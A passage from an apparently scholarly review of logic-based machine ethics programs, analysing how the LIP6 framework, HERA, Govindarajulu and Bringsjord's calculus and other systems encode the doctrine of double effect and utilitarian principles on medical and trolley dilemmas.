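The 2018 French article also changes several rules. Each right is now tied to the state it protects, which for the right to life is the fluent "this person is alive". An event is bad if it ends that state and good only if it brings the state about, as a cure does for a right to health. Berreby and colleagues say that not violating a right is no longer enough to count as a good, so thefts that kill nobody no longer earn credit, and neither does leaving patients ill. They did not rerun the medical dilemma with this rule. With the right to life alone, the scores would be −20, −25 and −30. Alpha would still be the choice under act utilitarianism, but all three treatments would be ruled out under benefits versus costs.

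Each modality also gets two weights, one for good and one for bad, because people often think it worse to do harm than to fail to do good. Under helpfulness, act utilitarianism favours Gamma until the weights make a death count 3.5 times as much as a cure, favours Alpha after that, and never ranks Beta first.

Three smaller changes repair faults in the 2017 rules:

- The Kantian rule now considers only bad effects, so it permits the harmless treatment that leaves one patient uncured. It still permits the poisoning.
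- The rule-utilitarian sum keeps each score with its action, so equal scores no longer merge.
- An action now counts among its own consequences. Before, a lie that led to nothing further added nothing to its own total, even if honesty was one of the values.

The medical dilemma returns with six variants of the disease, and the program now divides the 100 patients into twenty groups of five. The total numbers of cured and killed are unchanged, but the principle of least bad consequence now permits all three treatments, not only Alpha as before. In the 2017 version, a single event killed 20, 25 or 30 people, depending on the treatment. Now each fatal event kills one group of five, so the worst event is equally bad under every treatment. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping affects the verdict, and they add a version of the principle that sums all the bad consequences of an action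 and permits only Alpha.

They also say that if a treatment cured one variant and killed nobody, the original version would permit only that treatment. The rule as printed does not give this result, because it compares only events that have a bad weight. The harmless treatment causes no such events, so the rule never ranks the deadly treatments as worse than it.

The verdict under rule utilitarianism also changes, because the programmer has sorted the treatments differently. Alpha complies with a rule against supporting animal experiments. Beta and Gamma, which have gone through clinical trials, comply with a rule against experimental treatments. The total is −5 for Alpha's rule and +25 for the rule Beta and Gamma share, so Alpha is now impermissible. Berreby and colleagues then add a second value, respect for the dead, which the thirty transplants violate. Gamma falls to −10, which lowers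 its shared total with Beta to −5 and makes Beta impermissible, although nothing about Beta has changed.

The second example is a trolley problem that offers both *push* and *switch*. Berreby and colleagues put two people on the side track instead of one so that the principles differ more clearly. They use the right to life and the causal rules for prevention, under which averting a bad event counts as a good. Pushing therefore scores 5 − 1 = +4 and switching scores 5 − 2 = +3.

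| Principle | Push | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| No purely detrimental actions | Permissible | Permissible |
| Least bad consequence (summed) | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Benefits versus costs | Permissible | Permissible |
| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Ban on killing | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Among the principles tested, only double effect permits the switch and forbids the push. If there had been one person on the side track, both actions would have scored +4 and act utilitarianism would have permitted both.

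The ban on killing needed a new rule for this example. The older rule checks for an event named `kills`, but the fatal event in the trolley story is named `crash`, so the older rule would have permitted both actions. The new rule checks for any event that ends the fluent "alive".

### What the programmer still decides

In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Berreby and colleagues give their fundamental ambition as "to displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself". They repeat the aim in 2017 and 2018. The medical dilemma shows how much a person still has to supply, and how far each choice can change the result:

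| A person supplies | In the medical dilemma | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| The modality | Helpfulness | With the right to life (2017 rule), act utilitarianism picks Alpha instead of Gamma |
| The weights | A death counts as much as a cure | Above 3.5 to 1, act utilitarianism picks Alpha |
| The aims | To cure | If every outcome were an aim, the Kantian rule would permit all three treatments |
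| Rule membership | All three are "uncertain cures" | With Alpha under a separate rule, rule utilitarianism rejects it |
| The division into events | One event covers all the deaths | With one event per group of five, the unsummed least-bad rule permits all three |
| The options | Three treatments | Giving no treatment, at a score of 0, would beat Alpha under helpfulness |

The action model is supposed to be free of ethics, and it contains no moral words. But the person who writes it decides how to divide a scenario into events and which options to include, and these decisions can change a moral verdict.

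Berreby and colleagues would reply that their framework is meant to make such choices explicit. In the 2007 trolley program, the programmer labelled a particular killing as intentional, and the verdict followed almost directly from that label. In their framework, a person writes general statements, such as "curing displays helpfulness", which several principles share. Anyone who disagrees with a statement can find it, change it and run the case again. In 2018 they also make a more modest claim, that breaking down how the good and the right are determined should reduce the bias of building ethical information directly into a decision procedure.

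This is a real gain, but it is larger for some theories than for others. With the 2018 theory of rights, the programmer declares once that the right to life protects being alive, and the program works out which events violate it. The theory of values does much less. Berreby and colleagues call it minimal and say that the burden falls mainly on specifying modalities. They also criticise a logic by Emiliano Lorini that takes each possible world's degree of desirability as given, because determining those degrees would be the real work of formalising ethics. Much the same criticism applies to their own theory of values. A person still supplies most of the moral premises from which the program derives its verdicts.

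Later work at LIP6 has concentrated on the weights. *Qualification et quantification du Bien et du Mal* (2021), the description of a doctoral project that Bourgne supervises, notes that every framework of this kind needs someone to specify, and often to quantify, what is good and bad. It also warns that a simple sum can favor concentrating all the misfortune on a few people. For example, 9 units of harm to one person total less than 1 unit to each of ten people. The 2018 article had already mentioned an alternative, totaling the effects on each person separately and judging an action by whoever ends up worst off.

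Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), in *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, go further and avoid quantification, which they argue can introduce arbitrary variables that bias the decision. They count the 2017 framework among those that use weights without proposing a way to obtain them. In their model, each criterion only ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings. One such rule, Copeland's, gives an option a point for every rival it beats on a majority of criteria and half a point for every draw. A user can also give some criteria absolute priority over others.

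They test the model on three job-recommendation systems, ranked by privacy, fairness and performance. The first system comes top under all four orders of priority they try. It ties with the second when fairness and performance jointly take priority over privacy, and with the third when fairness and privacy jointly take priority over performance, so the result still depends on priorities set by a person. The method would also need priorities to settle the medical dilemma. If "fewest deaths" and "most cures" have equal priority, every pair of treatments draws, so all three tie. Putting deaths first selects Alpha, and putting cures first selects Gamma.

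## The doctrine of double effect here and in other logic-based systems

The doctrine of double effect was the first principle that Berreby and colleagues put into logic. An action with both good and bad effects is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

- Nature of the act: the action is good or morally indifferent in itself.
- Means-end: the good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
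- Right intention: the agent intends only the good effect.
- Proportionality: the good effect is at least as great as the bad effect.

In the 2015 program, a single test covers both the means-end and the right-intention conditions. Berreby and colleagues argue that to use an event as a means is to intend it. They add that the two conditions coincide only when intentions are not modeled explicitly.

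### *Push* and *switch* in the 2015 program

An event is undesirable in this program if it ends a fluent that the programmer has declared to be a right, such as being alive. Both trolley actions meet the condition on the nature of the act, since throwing the switch only moves the train and pushing the onlooker only moves the onlooker. Berreby and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bare act of pushing, unlike lying or stealing, is not wrong in itself.

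An agent can do good by causing a good event or preventing a bad one, and can do harm by causing a bad event or preventing a good one. The means test therefore has four rules:

| The action | That event, in turn | Can the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a bad event | Causes a good event | Yes |
| Causes a bad event | Prevents a bad event | Yes |
| Prevents a good event | Prevents a bad event | No |
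| Prevents a good event | Causes a good event | No |

The rule that matters for the trolley cases is this one, with the variable names written out:

```
impermissible(Action) :- occurs(Action, T),
                         consequence(Action, Harm),
                         prevents(Harm, Averted),
                         undesirable(Harm),
                         undesirable(Averted).
```

In *push*, the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the workmen. Both crashes end lives, so the program forbids the push. In *switch*, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the workmen, and the crash with the walker prevents no other death. The rule that forbids the push therefore does not apply, and the program permits throwing the switch because one death is fewer than five. If the five people were on the side track and the one on the main track, the proportionality rule would forbid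 throwing the switch.

The two rules that can never apply require the same event both to happen and not to happen. An action prevents an event only if the event never happens, but the program works out what an event causes or prevents only if it does happen. The rules were meant to cover harms done by preventing something good, as when a researcher destroys a patient's medicine so that the patient stays ill and can take part in a trial. The trolley verdicts do not depend on them.

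The proportionality rule has a different fault because it compares events in pairs. Suppose an action causes three crashes that kill two people each and prevents one crash that would have killed five. The program permits this action, which kills six people to save five, because no single crash kills more than five. The rule also needs a good effect to compare with the bad one. If the track ahead were empty, pushing the onlooker under the train would save no one, but none of the 2015 rules would forbid it. In 2017, Berreby and colleagues acknowledged that the doctrine does not cover purely harmful actions and recommended combining it with a consequentialist principle.

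### The three treatments and the missing rules of 2017

The 2017 version replaces the comparison in pairs with the principle of benefits versus costs, which uses an action's total weight. Slightly shortened, its rules are:

```
imp(dde1, Action) :- bad(Action, People, Modality).
imp(dde2, Action) :- cons(Sim, Action, T1, Harm),
                     cons(Sim, Harm, T2, Benefit),
                     bad(Harm, P1, M1),
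                     good(Benefit, P2, M2).
imp(dde3, Action) :- imp(benefitsCosts, Action).
```

In the medical dilemma, giving a treatment is never bad in itself, so the verdicts depend on the other two rules. Gamma fails under both theories of the Good, helpfulness and the right to life, because thirty of its cures need organs from patients it has killed. Beta passes under both. Alpha fails under helpfulness because it kills more patients than it cures, but passes under the right to life, where the 2017 rules give it a positive total.

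The printed rules do not produce all of these verdicts. The last rule refers to `benefitsCosts`, but the principle is named `benCosts` elsewhere in the program. No rule derives `imp(benefitsCosts, Action)`, so negation as failure treats it as false and the proportionality condition has no effect. As printed, the rules would permit Alpha under helpfulness. The published table lists Alpha as impermissible, so the program that produced it presumably used the right name.

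The lack of prevention rules is a more serious problem. If a programmer runs the trolley cases under the 2017 right to life, with the story adjusted so that there is only one train, each causal trace contains one death and nothing about the five, so each action has a total of −1. The means rule applies to neither action because it needs a good event. The doctrine therefore no longer distinguishes the two cases. It forbids both actions if the name is corrected and permits both if the name is left as printed.

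A programmer could restore the distinction by adding an automatic event, "the five are spared", that happens once no train is heading for them. In *switch*, throwing the switch would bring this about directly. In *push*, the fatal crash would bring it about, so the means rule would apply. But the programmer would then have to write a similar event for every harm that someone might avert.

The 2018 French article restores prevention and keeps only the two means rules that can apply. With these rules, Berreby and colleagues again get the standard trolley verdicts. Preventing something good now counts against an action in its total, but it still cannot count as a means. The naming error recurs in a new form, because the doctrine's last rule still refers to `benefitsCosts` although the principle is now called `benC`. As printed, the rules would again permit Alpha, which the table rejects.

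This version's condition on the nature of the act is also very strict. Berreby and colleagues mention that a kidney transplant can be good for the recipient's right to health and bad for the donor's. If a programmer encoded the transplant as a single action, the doctrine would forbid it as bad in itself, even if the donor had volunteered.

### Can a program infer intentions from means?

The merged test works for *push* and *switch* because in those cases the agent intends the harm if and only if the harm is a means. This equivalence fails in some other cases.

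Suppose an agent throws the switch because he wants the walker dead, and saving the five is incidental to him. The events are the same as in the ordinary *switch* case, so the program permits his action even though he intends her death.

The opposite error occurs when a side effect happens to do some good. Suppose the agent wants only to save the five, but the walker is an organ donor and her kidney cures a patient. If the transplant is an automatic event, as in the 2018 medical example, her death leads to a good event. The program then forbids the switch, because the rule applies if the harm leads to any good, whether or not the agent was aiming at it.

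A death can count as a means of preventing the same person's later death. In the 2018 medical story, only a living patient can die, so a side effect that kills a patient today prevents a disease from killing that patient tomorrow. If the program uses the prevention rules, it counts this as one bad event preventing another and forbids the treatment, however many people the treatment cures.

The result also depends on how the programmer describes the crash. Strictly speaking, the agent in *push* needs the onlooker's body to stop the train but does not need the onlooker to die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The LIP6 programs avoid it by representing the collision and the death as one event. If a programmer represented them as two, the event that stops the train would no longer be the one that ends a life. No bad event would then prevent another, so the 2018 rules would permit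 the push.

Some philosophers also deny that an agent necessarily intends every means they use. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the main track, and the diverted trolley would reach the five if it did not hit the person on the loop. The LIP6 rules would forbid the diversion. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits it, on the grounds that an agent can act because a harm will occur without intending the harm. Berreby and colleagues cite Kamm's doctrine in 2015 as a reason to model intention explicitly. They admit in both the 2017 paper and the French article that their framework handles intention only implicitly, and leave explicit modelling to future work.

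### Three other systems

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intention explicitly. Their deontic cognitive event calculus extends the event calculus with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, uses a list of goals and equations between facts. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe and extend HERA in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote a simpler formal model at ONERA.

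| System | Cause | Intention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | Chains of actual events, plus prevention | None: a harmful means counts as intended | A list of permissible actions |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Event calculus, plus a test that removes whoever is involved in the harm | An explicit operator | A check of each condition by a theorem prover |
| HERA | What would be false if the action or fact were false | Goals listed for each action | Permissible actions under several principles |
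| Bonnemains and colleagues | Links from decision to event to outcome, written by hand | None: the agent is assumed never to wish for harm | Acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined |

### Explicit intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use two self-driving cars to show why intention matters. Each car must hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, though their actions, options and utilities are the same. Verifying compliance therefore requires access to a system's intentions as well as its actions, so the system cannot be a complete black box.

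In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley simulations, two people are in danger and the agent can save them with an action that kills a third. The programmers write in an obligation to save the two, and the logic derives an intention to save them from the agent's belief that it has this obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises. The intention operator also does not distinguish the two trolley cases, because the agent intends the same rescue in both. Only a separate condition, that the harm must not be a means to the rescue, distinguishes them.

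To test that condition, they remove every statement about the people or things involved in the harm and check whether the good effect still follows. Without the person on the side track, the diverted trolley still misses the two, but without the person on the bridge, the trolley kills them, so the person on the bridge was a means. (The printed formula mistakenly keeps the statements about the person and deletes the rest, contrary to the explanation in the text.) This test handles the problem of closeness better than the LIP6 rules do because it removes the person on the bridge altogether, so it doesn't matter whether the collision and the death are one event or two.

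The test can also remove too much. Suppose a worker has just repaired the side track and is still standing on it. If the program deletes every statement that mentions her, it also deletes the repair, so the trolley can no longer take the side track and the two people die. The test then wrongly classifies her death as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect and give a simpler example, in which someone breaks a window with a bat. The window is part of both the cause and the effect, so removing it makes the test hard to interpret.

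Prevention also causes trouble in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system. Each death has a utility of −1, and the net utility of an action must exceed 0.5. An action that saves two people but kills one has a net utility of +1, but only if a death that never happens counts as a fluent that the action ends. Their formula for net utility adds up what an action starts and ends, but omits what it averts. They do simulate each story with and without the action, and comparing the two runs would identify the averted deaths.

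Berreby and colleagues object that this version of the doctrine relies on provability, which the calculus cannot express, so its agents cannot reason about the verdicts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already conceded this. They can express each condition inside the calculus but cannot yet derive statements such as "a knows that b knows that c's action complies". The objection is correct, but the LIP6 programs cannot express that statement either. They treat permissibility as an ordinary statement that other rules can use, but they cannot represent what an agent knows.

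Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticise the logic programs for lacking operators such as belief and intention. Adding these as ordinary predicates can produce contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the program may substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the detective does know that Moe is the killer. The LIP6 programs of 2015 to 2018 avoid this problem because they do not represent knowledge, but it would arise if someone added intentions or beliefs carelessly.

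The richer logic is harder to compute with. The prover described in Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler's *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) temporarily replaces each statement about a belief or obligation with a single symbol, which blocks substitutions like the one about Moe. It then alternates between ordinary first-order reasoning and the special rules for beliefs and obligations. The trolley proofs take about a second, but first-order logic is undecidable, so no prover can settle every question in it. This matters for the doctrine because two of its conditions require that there be no proof that the action is forbidden and no proof that the agent intends a harm. The LIP6 programs use a finite set of objects and times, so in principle a solver can always finish.

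### Goals and hand-written links

HERA's version of Kant's principle includes a test for using someone as a means, which also separates the trolley cases. A person is a means if the action has a consequence that affects that person and is needed for one of the action's goals. The person is also an end if one of the goals affects them positively. The action is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also an end. In *push*, the collision affects the onlooker and is needed to save the five, and no goal benefits the onlooker, so HERA would forbid the push. In *switch*, saving the five does not require hitting the walker, so the walker is not used as a means.

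HERA ties means to goals, which avoids two of the errors in the LIP6 rules. Using the walker's kidney to cure a patient would not make her death a means, because curing the patient is not one of the agent's goals. A poisoner could not justify a murder by naming the victim's death as the goal, because that goal does not benefit the victim. But HERA's test for causes is counterfactual, so, like other such tests, it can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. If a barrier further down the track would have stopped the train anyway, the collision would not be needed to save the five, and the onlooker would no longer count as a means.

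The method also requires someone to list the goals of every action. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty doing this. In JUNO, their extension of HERA, users list goals for the whole system, and any of these that an action causes counts as a goal of that action. This is easier for users, but intention then follows from causation, much as it does in the LIP6 programs. JUNO also lets developers use model checking, which examines the possible behaviours of a program, to verify that its settings respect chosen values in every context.

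Bonnemains and colleagues leave more to the programmer. For a trolley case with a fat man on the bridge, they state that pushing him leads to the trolley hitting him, that this kills him, and that his death leads to the five surviving. They also declare pushing to be bad in itself, which Berreby and colleagues deny, so the push fails two conditions. Doing nothing fails as well, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved, so the agent has no acceptable option under the doctrine. The LIP6 trolley programs do not evaluate inaction because they do not include it as an option.

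Sarmiento and colleagues criticise this approach for making a death an intrinsic effect of pulling the lever, which would make the action bad in itself, like shooting someone. Their complaint about hand-written causes is fair, but their conclusion does not follow for this model. Bonnemains and colleagues label each decision good, neutral or bad separately from its effects, so a programmer could label pulling the lever neutral.

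Bonnemains and colleagues criticise the 2015 program for measuring proportionality only by numbers of people. They instead state which harms are proportionate to which benefits, and apply this to a dilemma involving a military drone. The drone can block a missile that threatens civilians and be destroyed, or it can carry on and destroy the enemy's launcher, which would protect a munitions factory. Blocking the missile fails the doctrine of double effect because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Whether carrying on passes depends on how the programmers compare sets of effects. It passes if every harm needs only one benefit that justifies it, because the programmers have stated that protecting the factory justifies harm to the civilians. It fails if every benefit must justify some harm, because keeping the drone intact does not justify harming anyone.

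The verdict against blocking the missile leads Bonnemains and colleagues to ask whether a machine should be expected to sacrifice itself for a human life. The LIP6 rules have the same problem, since they would forbid an agent to jump in front of the train to save the five. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a revised doctrine that allows a harmful means if the agent knows that the bad effects fall only on itself. This would permit the jump, but it might not permit the drone to block the missile, because losing the drone also leaves the factory exposed.

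### Agents that judge one another

As Bonnemains and colleagues describe it, *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), by Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier, gives each agent beliefs, desires, values and moral rules. The agent uses these to work out which actions are possible, desirable and moral, and then chooses among them by its preferences. It can also assess how ethical other agents are. The LIP6 programs can evaluate someone else's action too, but they do not give each agent its own values and beliefs.

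Bonnemains and colleagues object that the model does not explain in detail what makes an action right or examine causal links between events. An agent of this kind could condemn another for breaking a moral rule against killing. To condemn *push* and accept *switch* under the doctrine of double effect, it would also need a causal model that shows which deaths were means.
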